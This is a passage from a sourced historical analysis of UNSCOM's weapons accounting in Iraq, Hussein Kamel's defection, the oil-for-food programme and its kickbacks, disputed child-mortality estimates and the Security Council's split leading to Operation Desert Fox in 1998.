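| Used before 1980, for instance in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran | 516 | Iraqi documents, partly confirmed by other sources |
| Used in tests, 1985 to 1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents, partly confirmed by other sources |
| Fired in the 1991 Gulf War | 93 | Iraqi documents, mostly confirmed by other sources |
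| Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors' own observation |
| Destroyed by Iraq in secret, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents and the remains of 83 engines |

UNSCOM considered 817 of the 819 imported missiles accounted for. It could trace them because missiles are large, their engines have serial numbers, and the foreign supplier handed over its delivery records. UNSCOM had much less success with the missiles and engines that Iraq had made itself, since no outside supplier could confirm how many there were.

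A balance is also wrong if its starting figure is wrong. In July 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from the inspector and did not return it. If the document was right, Iraq might have had thousands more bombs in 1991 than UNSCOM had assumed.

Biological weapons were harder to count because bacteria multiply, so UNSCOM also looked at growth medium, the nutrient used to grow them. Hospitals use it to grow bacteria from patients' samples, but a weapons factory can use it to grow anthrax. Foreign suppliers told UNSCOM that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of it in 1988 alone, and UNSCOM could account for only 22 tons.

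Iraq claimed that the other 17 tons had gone to four regional health clinics, all of which had burned down in riots after the war. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 17 tons would have lasted them about 85 years. Hospitals also buy the medium in packages of up to a kilogram, because it spoils soon after opening, whereas Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The imports also did not include the types that hospitals use most for diagnosis.

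UNSCOM had other clues. Al Hakam, which Iraq described as a plant for animal feed and biological pesticide, had a drier that made particles too fine to settle on crops but well suited to reaching people's lungs. Iraq listed only ten people as having worked on biological defence, and UNSCOM noticed that the list had senior officials and technicians but hardly anyone in between. It eventually found that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had worked on the programme.

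In April 1995 UNSCOM reported a high risk that Iraq had bought the missing medium to make biological warfare agents, though the evidence did not prove that Iraq had made weapons. The finding made it hard to argue in the Council that Iraq had disarmed, and Tucker says it helped keep the embargo in place when France and Russia wanted to lift it.

### Hussein Kamel and the chicken farm

Iraq also wanted relief from sanctions. In May 1995 Tariq Aziz, its deputy prime minister, told Ekeus that Iraq would discuss the biological programme if it saw a prospect of relief. UNSCOM then reported that its work on chemical weapons and missiles was mostly done. On 1 July Iraq admitted for the first time that it had produced biological agents for offensive use, but denied putting them into weapons.

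Later that month Saddam Hussein threatened to stop cooperating unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions, and his foreign minister set a deadline of 31 August. On 4 August Iraq gave Ekeus a written declaration that still denied weaponization. Three days later Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left for Jordan.

Aziz withdrew the deadline within a week. On 17 August Iraq told Ekeus to disregard the new declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with botulinum toxin, anthrax and aflatoxin, a fungal poison that can cause liver cancer. It had deployed them at four sites in January 1991.

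On 20 August, as he was about to leave Iraq, Ekeus complained publicly that he had not received a single document. An Iraqi general soon contacted him and suggested he stop at Kamel's farm on the way to the airfield. In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus's team found boxes containing more than half a million pages, along with videotapes, computer disks and banned missile parts. Most of the papers concerned the nuclear programme. Others led Iraq to admit that it had made and stored much more of the nerve agent VX than it had declared.

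Iraq's claim that Kamel hid all this without the leadership's knowledge is hard to believe. The Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995) records Saddam and his senior advisers discussing the biological file, and what Ekeus might make of it, six months before Kamel left.

Iraq admitted producing biological agents five weeks before Kamel defected. It admitted weaponizing them and handed over the documents before Ekeus questioned him in Amman, on 22 August according to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*. The common claim that Kamel revealed Iraq's biological weapons therefore does not fit the dates. His defection probably mattered most because the Iraqi government did not know what he would say and wanted to speak first. The UN (1995) acknowledged in December that the new admissions had saved the inspectors considerable time.

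### What UNSCOM destroyed, and what Iraq destroyed in secret

By March 1998, the UN (1998) reported, UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of:

- 48 operational long-range missiles, 6 mobile launchers and 60 fixed launch pads, of which 32 were still under construction
- 38,537 chemical munitions, some filled and some empty
- 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make it
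- 426 pieces of chemical production equipment
- the whole of Al Hakam, which UNSCOM blew up in 1996

Kelley writes that by the end of 1992 inspectors had destroyed most of Iraq's nuclear facilities and had accounted for, destroyed or removed the highly enriched material.

Iraq destroyed more missiles than UNSCOM did. In March 1992 it revealed that it had left about two thirds of its operational missiles, along with other weapons, out of its first declaration and had secretly destroyed them in the summer of 1991. Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy its weapons under international supervision, so destroying them unsupervised was a violation. It also created a serious practical problem, because the inspectors could no longer count the weapons.

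Iraq later explained the lack of records by saying that "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody", according to an UNSCOM account republished by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), an American research centre. But Iraq had also overstated how many missiles it had destroyed, declaring 89 in 1992, to conceal that it was making its own engines. It moved debris between sites and gave false dates. For example, it said it had destroyed 15 special warheads at a desert site on 9 July 1991, but an aerial photograph taken that day showed no warheads and no sign of destruction.

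Inspectors spent years digging for the remains of weapons that Iraq said it had destroyed. Iraq said it had blown up missile engine parts, dug them up again, melted them and thrown some into rivers. It presented 91 metal ingots as the melted parts, but only 24 showed traces of missile parts. Iraq also said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent and that the contents would have decayed anyway. UNSCOM then tested a dozen similar shells and found that the agent was still at least 94 percent pure.

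The biological gaps were worse, and a later team of experts could not verify any part of Iraq's biological balance, including the growth medium, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the Activities of the Special Commission*. Iraq may have been telling the truth about much of the destruction, but by then it had no convincing way to prove this. UNMOVIC concluded that proving a negative is very difficult, and often impossible, for any inspected country.

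The inspectors destroyed some evidence as well. In 1991 they feared that the inspections might end early, so they broke up centrifuges and later demolished nuclear buildings without studying them fully. Kelley regrets this, because it left analysts unable to tell how far some of Iraq's experiments had got. When the analysts later asked, Iraqi officials sometimes answered that the inspectors ought to know what they had destroyed.

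### What produced the results

The threat of force helped inspectors gain access. It helped to secure the release of the documents in September 1991 and to restore UNSCOM's flights in 1993, though at the Agriculture Ministry it worked too slowly to save the archives. But it could not make Iraq tell the truth. Iraq's biggest admissions, in July and August 1995, followed years of investigation, Iraq's attempt to win relief from sanctions and Kamel's defection, rather than a military threat.

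UNSCOM needed the right to go anywhere, but surprise inspections became less productive as Iraq learned how UNSCOM worked. Tucker reports that surprise visits to undeclared sites revealed a great deal at first, but that after 1992 inspectors repeatedly found nothing. Iraqi agents had bugged their hotel rooms and offices and tapped their telephones. When Ekeus met Kamel in Jordan, Kamel recognized UNSCOM's interpreter as one of his own spies. But some of the sites may have been empty because Iraq had already destroyed what was there.

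Inspectors used their technical skill to catch lies that searches missed, but they also made mistakes. Many concluded that Al Hakam could not have made biological weapons because it lacked the safety equipment a Western plant would have needed. In fact, Iraq had accepted greater danger to its workers.

UNMOVIC gives the monitoring system much of the credit for Iraq's restraint. It says that Iraq halted concealed missile projects once monitoring was fully working, and that Kamel and other senior Iraqis described the inspections as a deterrent. But UNMOVIC was judging a system it had inherited, and its claim that Iraq resumed banned missile work only after the inspectors left in 1998 is too generous. In November 1995 Jordan intercepted a large shipment of missile components bound for Iraq. UNSCOM found that Iraqi authorities had been buying guidance parts for banned missiles, and it recovered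 similar parts from the Tigris. These parts alone were far from a working missile force.

A comparison with South Africa suggests that missing records were only part of the problem in Iraq. South Africa secretly dismantled its nuclear weapons and destroyed most of the records before inviting the IAEA in 1993 to verify the dismantlement. Its government cooperated, and the inspectors understood the main facts within about six months, although the IAEA did not formally conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010. Iraq had many more kinds of weapon to account for, but it had also lied so often that inspectors had good reason to doubt even its true statements.

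UNMOVIC warns that the inspectors' power to go anywhere at any time "is unlikely to be a blue print for future inspections", because it came out of a war that the Security Council's members had supported. UNMOVIC prefers inspections set up by agreement to those set up under threat of military action, but thinks both need military, economic and political pressure and the support of all the Council's permanent members.

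## The embargo and the oil-for-food programme

Between military crises, the main pressure on Iraq came from the trade embargo. The Council had imposed it under Resolution 661 to get Iraq out of Kuwait, but kept it after the war to enforce disarmament.

### Paragraph 22 and the reverse veto

Resolution 687 set different tests for ending different parts of the embargo. Under paragraph 22, lifting the ban on buying Iraqi goods, in practice mostly oil, depended only on disarmament and the compensation scheme. The ban on selling goods to Iraq no longer covered food or medicine. Under paragraph 21, the UN Security Council would review the rest of that ban every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", including its record on all relevant resolutions. The ban on selling arms to Iraq would last until the Council decided otherwise.

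Formally, Iraq could sell oil again if it disarmed, even if the Council still objected to its other behaviour. But the Council first had to agree that Iraq had disarmed, and the reverse veto let one permanent member block that agreement even if the other fourteen members were satisfied. David Caron, an American lawyer, proposed a way around this in 1993, and Galbraith (2021) compares his proposal with the mechanism behind snapback in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

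The reverse veto kept other governments legally bound by the embargo, but enforcement depended on each government policing its own companies and borders. A government that could not get the embargo lifted could therefore stop enforcing it.

### What Iraq could gain by complying

In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the new US secretary of state, said she disagreed with governments that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had complied on weapons of mass destruction. The Independent quoted her as saying, "Iraq's behaviour and intentions must change before our policy can change." Iraq replied in a letter to the Council that this contradicted paragraph 22 (United Nations, 1997).

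Iraq was right about its oil exports. Albright had a better case on imports, since paragraph 21 let the Council consider Iraq's conduct more generally. Her demand that Iraq prove its peaceful intentions also echoed the resolution's preamble. It was still a hard test to pass, because nobody can verify a government's intentions the way inspectors can count missiles.

In February 1998 Iraq reached an agreement with Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, on inspectors' access. The Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals* reported that the United States would block any easing of the economic sanctions even if Iraq kept the agreement. A State Department spokesman said that Iraq had to comply with all relevant resolutions, for example by accounting for 600 missing Kuwaitis, and that lifting sanctions was "a long way off".

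Such statements weakened Iraq's reasons to cooperate. A full disclosure would reveal the government's remaining secrets and probably raise new questions about its old lies. If the United States was going to veto relief anyway, Iraq would get little in return, except perhaps less bombing. It made more sense for Iraq to persuade other governments to stop enforcing the embargo.

But the American position does not explain why Iraq started hiding weapons. Iraq made its first false declaration only fifteen days after the Council made the offer in paragraph 22. American officials also had a serious worry, since free oil exports would bring Iraq billions of dollars a year and make rearming much easier. In Resolution 1284 of 1999, the Council offered only to suspend sanctions, as the Washington Institute's *Nuclear Arms Inspections in Iraq* (2002) points out.

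### Oil for food, step by step

In 1991, the Council first offered to let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine. Iraq refused, officially because the scheme infringed its sovereignty. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) found that Iraqi leaders also feared a relief programme would reduce the pressure on the Council to lift sanctions altogether. The secretary-general had set up the inquiry in 2004 under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank.

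The Iraqi leaders were probably right. By early 1995 support for sanctions was weakening in the Council, and the United States proposed a more attractive scheme to help preserve them, which became Resolution 986. Iraq rejected it as well, but reconsidered after Hussein Kamel's defection that August ended its hopes of early relief. The talks took about fifty meetings in the first half of 1996. Iraq also promised a go-between at least $13.5 million, part of it meant for the secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali. Volcker's inquiry found that well over $1 million reached two intermediaries, but no evidence that Boutros-Ghali received any of it or knew about the payments.

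Iraq exported its first oil under the programme in December 1996, and the first supplies arrived in March 1997. The programme worked like this:

1. Iraq chose the companies that would buy its oil, and they signed contracts with its State Oil Marketing Organization.
2. Each month, independent oil experts working for the UN negotiated a price formula with Iraq. The 661 Committee, on which all fifteen Council members sat, had to approve the formula. Two of the experts could then approve individual contracts.
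3. Tankers loaded the oil at a Turkish port or a platform in the Persian Gulf, while inspectors from a Dutch company monitored the loading.
4. The buyers paid into a UN escrow account at a French bank, BNP, so the Iraqi government never received the money directly.
5. The UN initially set aside 53 percent for supplies in southern and central Iraq, 13 percent for the Kurdish north and about 30 percent for victims of the invasion of Kuwait. Smaller shares paid for administration and the weapons inspectors.
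6. Iraq proposed what to buy, and the secretary-general approved the plan. Iraqi ministries then chose the suppliers, except in the north, where UN agencies did most of the buying.
7. UN officials checked each contract and sent it to the 661 Committee, which approved it unless a member objected within a set time.
8. Inspectors certified the goods at the border, and BNP paid the supplier.

A member that suspected a military use, or wanted more information, could put a contract on hold. The United States placed most of the holds. Many goods were hard to judge because they had both civilian and military uses. Iraq had run weapons programmes behind a pesticide business and a vaccine plant. But a hold on a pump or a generator could delay repairs to a water system.

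The 661 Committee took all its decisions by unanimous consent, so even its elected members had a veto. Any one member could stop a shipment, but could also stop the committee from responding to a violation. Its rules did not require it to investigate violations, though it did have to report illegal arms trafficking to the Council.

The programme grew much larger than its designers had planned. Iraq could at first sell up to $2 billion of oil every 180 days, then about $5.3 billion from February 1998, and as much as it liked from December 1999. The Council had to renew the programme roughly every six months, whereas the embargo continued without a vote. A permanent member that disliked the embargo therefore gained nothing by vetoing a renewal, because a veto would have stopped the relief and left the embargo in place.

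### Surcharges, kickbacks and smuggling

Iraq could choose its customers and suppliers, so it could demand secret payments from them. In autumn 2000 it began requiring oil buyers to pay a surcharge, usually between 10 and 30 cents a barrel, into bank accounts it controlled or in cash at its embassies. To leave buyers enough profit to pay the surcharge, Iraq asked the UN to set the official price below the market price. The UN refused, and Iraq's oil trade stopped for the first twelve days of December.

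The dispute cost the programme over $2 billion in expected revenue by February 2001, while surcharges earned Iraq only about $229 million in two years. Iraq may have misjudged the market, but it also seems to have valued money it controlled much more highly than money in the UN's account.

The United States proposed allowing sales only to established oil companies. Russia, which had the most buyers, said there was not enough evidence that Iraq was imposing surcharges, and the committee could not agree. In October 2001 the United States and Britain used the requirement for unanimous consent to withhold approval of the price until after the tankers had loaded, when the oil's market value was known. This left middlemen less profit from which to pay Iraq, and Iraq dropped the surcharge in September 2002.

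Kickbacks on imports brought in far more money and met even less resistance. A supplier willing to sell goods for $1 million might write a contract for $1.1 million, pay Iraq $100,000 as an "after-sales-service fee", and recover it from the escrow account. Iraq also charged suppliers inflated fees for transporting goods inland. In 2001 and 2002 UN officials sent the committee at least seventy reports raising concerns about contract prices. Iraq was demanding kickbacks on all of these contracts at the time, but the committee's members apparently put only one on hold because of its price.

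The largest leak was outside the programme altogether. Volcker's inquiry estimated Iraq's illicit income from 1997 to 2003 as follows:

| Source | Income in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Oil sold to Jordan | 3,377 |
| Oil sold to Syria | 3,132 |
| Oil sold to Turkey | 807 |
| Oil sold to Egypt | 45 |
| Other border trade | 1,030 |
| Kickbacks on imported goods | 1,583 |
| Surcharges on oil | 229 |
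| Total | 10,203 |

Iraq had already earned another $2.6 billion from oil sales to Jordan before the programme started.

The border inspectors had no mandate to report smuggling, since their job was to check goods that the programme had financed. But the Council knew about the trade. Jordan had repeatedly asked for permission to import Iraqi oil under Article 50 of the Charter, which lets states consult the Council when sanctions against another country hurt them. The 661 Committee "took note" without allowing or forbidding the trade. Turkey applied in 1996, and the committee put off its request for several years before dropping it from the agenda.

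The United States tolerated both countries' trade with Iraq but objected when Syria reopened an old oil pipeline from Iraq in November 2000. Russia and France were reluctant to act against Syria, and the committee could not even agree to send Syria a letter asking about the pipeline. In 2002 Syria joined the Council and therefore the committee, where it could veto any inquiry. Smuggling by sea was easier to reduce because American and allied warships could intercept it and Iran eventually helped.

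### Which countries' companies gained

Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies under the programme and bought $34.5 billion of goods from 3,614 companies. Russian companies bought almost a third of the oil and French companies came second, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005). Iraqi officials told the inquiry that they had favoured Russia, France and China because these permanent members were more sympathetic to ending sanctions. Iraq also gave rights to buy oil to politicians, campaigners and others it hoped would help. They could pass the rights to a trading company for a commission. Benon Sevan, the UN official who ran the programme, secretly benefited from such rights.

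The list of contract holders shows only roughly who made money. Russian officials said many of the suppliers registered in their country were shell companies, and American companies bought much of the oil that Iraq had nominally sold to Russians. About 36 percent of the oil ended up in the United States, although Iraq had almost completely stopped selling directly to American companies in 1998.

Dawn reported that kickbacks came from companies and individuals in 66 countries, and Reuters' *U.N. report charges that 2,000 firms made illicit payments to Iraq* (2005) named DaimlerChrysler, Siemens and Volvo. The inquiry linked kickbacks to the contracts of 2,253 companies and surcharges to those of 139. It warned that these links did not prove each company knew about the payments, since an agent or a later buyer might have made them.

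Iraq chose countries that already seemed friendly, so Russian and French policy may have attracted the contracts rather than resulted from them. Early in the programme, Iraq also gave oil to American companies, hoping that Washington would soften its position. When nothing changed, it gave the oil to Russian companies instead. The contracts probably made existing disagreements harder to settle, because companies in the sympathetic countries now stood to lose business.

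### How many children died

The embargo did its greatest political damage through reports that it was killing Iraqi children. In 1991 an international team of researchers interviewed families across Iraq and estimated that deaths before the age of five had risen from 43 per 1,000 children in the years before the war to 128 per 1,000 in the first eight months of 1991. Those months included the bombing and the uprisings as well as sanctions.

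A smaller 1995 survey in Baghdad, under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, put the rate at 245 per 1,000 and led to an estimate of 567,000 child deaths from sanctions. The Iraqi government had supplied the interviewers. When researchers went back with foreign supervisors in 1996 and 1997, mothers did not confirm many of the deaths, and some turned out to have been miscarriages or stillbirths. One of the original authors published these corrections, but they got little attention. Meanwhile, a television interviewer had asked Albright about half a million dead children, and she had replied that the price was worth it.

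The most influential survey came in 1999 and covered 24,000 households in southern and central Iraq. It showed the child death rate rising from 56 per 1,000 in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF said that 500,000 fewer children would have died from 1991 to 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. The estimate therefore included lost progress as well as any increase in deaths. The survey had a large sample and full birth histories, and an independent panel found nothing wrong with it. However, the Iraqi government had again provided the interviewers.

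Other researchers disagreed about the numbers even then. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* recounts that Blacker and colleagues were 95 percent certain that the war and sanctions had killed between 380,000 and 480,000 young children from 1991 to 1998, while Mason and colleagues put excess deaths at no more than 68,000 for 1991 to 1996. A 95 percent range normally allows for chance in choosing which families to survey, but not for false data.

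After the invasion, three large surveys, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, asked women throughout Iraq about all their children. All three put the child death rate for 1995 to 2000 at around 40 per 1,000 and showed only a slight rise between 1990 and 1991. In *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq*, Dyson (2009) noticed that two new sets of estimates showed no sharp increase. Once the third survey was available, Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) concluded in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* that Saddam Hussein's government had rigged the 1999 results to get sanctions lifted.

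Their evidence that the large increase did not happen is strong, because three surveys conducted without Saddam's government agreed with one another. Their account of the fraud is less certain, because they infer it from the mismatch between surveys and do not know whether officials influenced the interviews or changed the data afterwards. The later surveys also have weaknesses, since older women tend to leave out children who died long ago. The organizers of the 2004 survey thought deaths were missing and sent interviewers back to every household, but the second round still produced low figures.

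*The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, by the advocacy group GICJ, rejects the 2017 conclusion and describes Iraqis holding funerals for children almost daily. Children had also died in large numbers before the embargo, so the funerals alone cannot show how much child mortality rose.

The evidence that Iraqis suffered serious hardship is much better. Iraq had imported about 70 percent of its food before the Gulf War, and bombing had damaged its electricity, water and sewage systems. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites a 2003 Iraqi health ministry analysis that put the fall in health funding during the 1990s at 90 percent. It also describes malnutrition, shortages of medical supplies and diseases from dirty water. Sanctions were not the only cause, since income per person had already fallen by 57 percent during the war with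 Iran. Government rations helped prevent worse hardship, and Volcker's inquiry credited oil-for-food with maintaining minimal standards of nutrition and health.

A low death toll in Iraq would not show that embargoes are harmless elsewhere. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, a study of many countries, finds that sanctions damage health about as much as armed conflict does, although the effect is especially strong for unilateral and American sanctions.

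Officials who saw conditions in Iraq did not need the 1999 survey to object to the embargo. Denis Halliday, the UN's humanitarian coordinator in Baghdad, resigned in protest in 1998, and his successor, Hans von Sponeck, did the same in 2000. Governments could not easily dismiss them as Iraqi propagandists, because both men had run the relief effort.

Before the invasion, opponents also used the false figures to warn what another war might do to Iraqi children. People still cited the figures after the embargo ended. In 2010 Tony Blair, who had been British prime minister during the invasion, told an official inquiry that child mortality had fallen from 130 per 1,000 to 40 as a result of removing Saddam. The later surveys indicate that the rate had been about 40 all along.

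### The 2002 goods list

In mid-2001 the United States and Britain tried to make sanctions less harmful to civilians by easing approval of civilian goods, and harder to evade by controlling all of Iraq's border trade. China, France and Russia opposed the border controls, as did neighbouring countries that had grown used to trading freely with Iraq.

In May 2002 the Council unanimously adopted only the part about civilian goods, as Resolution 1409. The resolution introduced a long list of goods with possible military uses. Experts from UNMOVIC and the IAEA checked each contract for listed items. UN officials could approve contracts that had none, and only the rest went to the 661 Committee. This extended to civilian goods in general a practice the Council had already begun for food, medicine and some other supplies. Most civilian goods could now be approved without waiting to see whether any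 of the committee's fifteen governments objected, and the United States could be blamed for fewer delays.

The new rule did nothing about smuggling. It also came only ten months before the invasion, too late to show whether a narrower embargo could have won back support.

### Did sanctions contain Iraq?

George Lopez and David Cortright, two American scholars of sanctions, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2004 that the embargo had worked. They said it had pushed Iraq to accept inspections, kept most of the country's oil money out of Saddam's hands, and stopped him from rebuilding his army or buying what he needed for banned weapons. By then, searches in occupied Iraq had found no weapons stockpiles.

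The revenue figures partly support the view that sanctions limited Iraq's ability to buy weapons. During the programme Iraq earned roughly $73 billion from legal and smuggled oil sales, and its illicit income came to about 14 percent of that. Most of the rest went into a UN account that could not lawfully be used to buy weapons. Volcker's inquiry, which had no reason to favour the programme, also concluded that it had helped international efforts to keep weapons of mass destruction from Saddam.

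But $10 billion is enough to pay for a lot of weapons research. The inquiry's estimates of production and sales imply that the share of Iraq's exported oil that bypassed the programme grew from about 8 percent in 1999 to about 25 percent in 2002. Iraqi ministries also used the programme to buy trucks and other equipment for the defence ministry, the weapons industry and the intelligence service, which were not allowed to take part.

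The embargo's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of the inspections and the threat of bombing. The years from 1999 to late 2002 offer a partial test, because the embargo continued with no inspectors in the country. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq resumed work on banned missiles in that period. Sanctions made rearmament slower and more expensive, but they did not show outsiders what Iraq was doing with its money. Lopez and Cortright make a good case that sanctions restrained Iraq for most of the decade. Their case is weaker for the years after 2002, since nobody had found a way to stop the trade through Syria, Jordan and Turkey.

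### Why governments stopped enforcing the embargo

Enforcement cost some countries much more than others. Jordan and Turkey lost trade while they obeyed the embargo, but the whole region benefited from a weaker Iraq whether or not they obeyed. Each violation also made the next one easier to justify. If Jordan could buy Iraqi oil with American consent, Syria had little reason to refuse it. Refusing would also have achieved less, because oil was already leaving by other routes.

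The Council might have kept Iraq's neighbours cooperating by compensating them or by bringing their trade into the programme. Britain and the Netherlands tried to do this for Turkey in 1999 but found too little support. By then the neighbours had contracts and routes to protect, and in January 2000 Turkey made a formal trade agreement with Iraq.

France and Russia had little to gain by defending the embargo, since they would have shared the blame for hungry children. Attacking it won them Iraqi goodwill and contracts. The American veto may have made their opposition easier, because they could call for an end to sanctions without having to deal with the consequences of lifting them. A complete end to sanctions might even have hurt their companies, because Iraq would then have had less need to reward friends on the Council.

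## 1997 to 1999: how agreement in the Council broke down

In June 1997 all fifteen members of the Security Council demanded that Iraq let inspectors in. Four months later, five members, three of them permanent, abstained on a resolution that threatened Iraqi officials for blocking inspections. The Council voted unanimously on inspections four more times over the next thirteen months, but its members no longer agreed on what should happen if Iraq disobeyed.

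| Resolution | Date | For, against, abstaining | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1115 | 21 June 1997 | 15, 0, 0 | Demanded access and threatened measures against officials who refused it |
| 1134 | 23 October 1997 | 10, 0, 5 | Threatened those officials with a travel ban |
| 1137 | 12 November 1997 | 15, 0, 0 | Imposed the travel ban |
| 1154 | 2 March 1998 | 15, 0, 0 | Warned Iraq of the "severest consequences" of any violation |
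| 1194 | 9 September 1998 | 15, 0, 0 | Suspended the regular reviews of sanctions |
| 1205 | 5 November 1998 | 15, 0, 0 | Condemned Iraq's "flagrant violation" of Resolution 687 |
| 1284 | 17 December 1999 | 11, 0, 4 | Replaced UNSCOM and offered to suspend sanctions |

### The expulsion of the American inspectors

Resolution 1134 was fairly mild. The travel ban would have affected only officials who obstructed inspectors, and Iraq could still avoid it by cooperating. China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia abstained anyway. The UN Security Council's *3826th Meeting* (1997) records their reasons. Russia complained that the sponsors refused even to mention a favourable IAEA report and were drawing up a blacklist before the Council had decided on sanctions. France thought a little more drafting could have kept the Council united.

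Some Council members pointed out that Iraq had blocked only six of 670 inspections. Bill Richardson, the US ambassador, replied that by this logic a man who entered a bank 670 times and robbed it six times would be substantially law-abiding. A low count of blocked inspections does not show compliance, because a government with something to hide needs to block only the inspections that would find it.

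Six days after the vote, Iraq announced that it would no longer accept Americans in UNSCOM's teams. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, quotes the letter in which Tariq Aziz blamed Resolution 1134 on American "pressure and blackmail". The abstentions may have encouraged Iraq to single out the Americans. But before the vote, Iraq's ambassador had threatened to end cooperation if the Council imposed new sanctions, so a unanimous vote might not have prevented the crisis.

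The Council responded by unanimously imposing the travel ban. Russia voted in favour but said that nobody could use the resolution to justify force. Iraq then expelled the American inspectors. Yevgeny Primakov, the Russian foreign minister, persuaded Iraq to reverse the expulsion and promised in return to work for a quick end to sanctions. The inspectors returned on 21 November.

### The presidential sites

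In December 1997 Iraq told Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus as head of UNSCOM, that inspectors could never enter its "presidential and sovereign" sites. In January it stopped another team because of its members' nationalities and proposed a three-month moratorium on visits to presidential and sensitive sites. The United States and Britain prepared to bomb Iraq.

Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad to give Saddam Hussein a way to back down. Annan and Aziz signed an agreement on 23 February. Iraq again promised immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access, and senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors to eight presidential sites. Annan acknowledged that the threat of force had helped.

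Inspectors had surveyed all eight sites by 4 April, and the IAEA reported no immediate sign of anything prohibited. This proved little, because Iraq had had months to empty them. Ekeus, however, told the Iraq Inquiry that he had never much believed Saddam would keep weapons material in his homes. Butler still had good reason to insist on access, because Iraq could have moved weapons or documents into any place inspectors had agreed not to enter.

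The Council endorsed Annan's agreement in Resolution 1154. Its members argued mainly about "automaticity", meaning whether an Iraqi violation would permit force without another vote. Britain and Japan, which had drafted the text, assured the others that they did not intend it to permit this. China, France and Russia each stated that it did not. The words "severest consequences" allowed the United States and Britain to threaten Iraq, while the other members could maintain that they had not agreed to a war.

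### How Iraq ended cooperation

Access improved that spring, and in May Butler reported enough cooperation for the travel ban to end. Nuclear disarmament seemed closest to completion. The Council had said it intended to move from nuclear disarmament to monitoring once Iraq had answered the IAEA's remaining questions. According to Jeremy Greenstock, who became British ambassador to the UN in July, the Council was close to agreeing that Iraq no longer sought nuclear weapons, but the United States blocked this because Iraq had not met every detailed requirement. The IAEA did still have questions, but Iraq saw the episode as evidence that cooperating would gain it nothing.

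On 3 August Butler refused Aziz's demand that he declare Iraq disarmed. Two days later Iraq suspended inspections, though it still allowed monitoring. Iraq wanted the Council to put UNSCOM under a board of the permanent members and move its headquarters out of New York, away from American influence.

Annan proposed a "comprehensive review" of what Iraq had done and what it still had to do. The United States objected to this as bargaining with Saddam, but most of the Council, including Britain, liked the idea. In Resolution 1194 the Council offered Iraq the review if it resumed cooperation, and suspended the regular sanctions reviews until it did. The suspension had little effect on Iraq, since the United States could veto sanctions relief anyway.

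On 30 October the Council agreed on an outline for the comprehensive review. The next day Iraq stopped UNSCOM's monitoring as well. Danilo Türk, the Slovenian ambassador, called this "really astonishing", because the Council had been moving to meet Iraq's concerns. Iraq later said that American objections had left the terms unclear. Also on 31 October, President Bill Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made Saddam's removal official American policy and authorized $97 million in military support for his opponents. Large majorities in Congress had already passed the bill, so Iraq could have been reacting to that even if it was not reacting to the signature.

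All fifteen members condemned Iraq in Resolution 1205. China voted in favour after the sponsors removed a finding that the situation threatened international peace. Members openly disagreed about the resolution's legal effect at the meeting where they adopted it. Russia welcomed the absence of any wording that could be read as permission to use force, while Greenstock said after the vote that a serious enough breach could revive the 1990 permission to use force.

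The United States and Britain planned air strikes for 14 November. Shortly before the attack, Iraq said it would resume cooperation, and after a day of clarifications the two governments called off the strikes. Tony Blair said there would be no further warnings.

### Operation Desert Fox

Butler reported on 15 December that Iraq had not kept its promise. UNSCOM had asked for twelve sets of documents and received one, which did not seem to contain the information UNSCOM wanted. Iraq had turned away a team because it came on a Friday, and inspectors had found one security headquarters empty. Butler concluded that UNSCOM could not do its disarmament work. The IAEA, by contrast, reported that Iraq had cooperated well enough for the agency to work efficiently.

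Iraq complained that Butler had picked out five incidents from 300 inspections, and Russia called his report distorted. The IAEA and UNSCOM may both have been right about Iraq's cooperation, because the IAEA had only a few questions left while UNSCOM was still looking for documents that Iraq did not want to provide. The incidents support Butler's conclusion that cooperation was incomplete, but they do not show that bombing would improve it.

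Annan suggested that the Council postpone the comprehensive review, give Iraq more time or hold the review anyway. The Council never chose. On American advice, Butler withdrew his staff without consulting it, and the United States and Britain began bombing on 16 December while its members were discussing his report. By 19 December they had fired more than 400 cruise missiles and carried out more than 200 aircraft strikes. Britain listed these targets:

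| Type of target | Number |
|---|---|
| Sites linked to banned weapons programmes | 30 |
| Air defences | 27 |
| Command, control and communications | 20 |
| Republican Guard, Saddam's elite troops | 10 |
| Airfields | 6 |
| Oil refinery linked to smuggling | 1 |

Only about a third of the targets were directly connected to banned weapons. Even so, the British defence ministry estimated that the bombing had set back Iraq's missile programme by one to two years and disrupted other weapons work for at least several months. Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser in 2003, later wrote that the bombing had done more damage than the Americans realized at the time.

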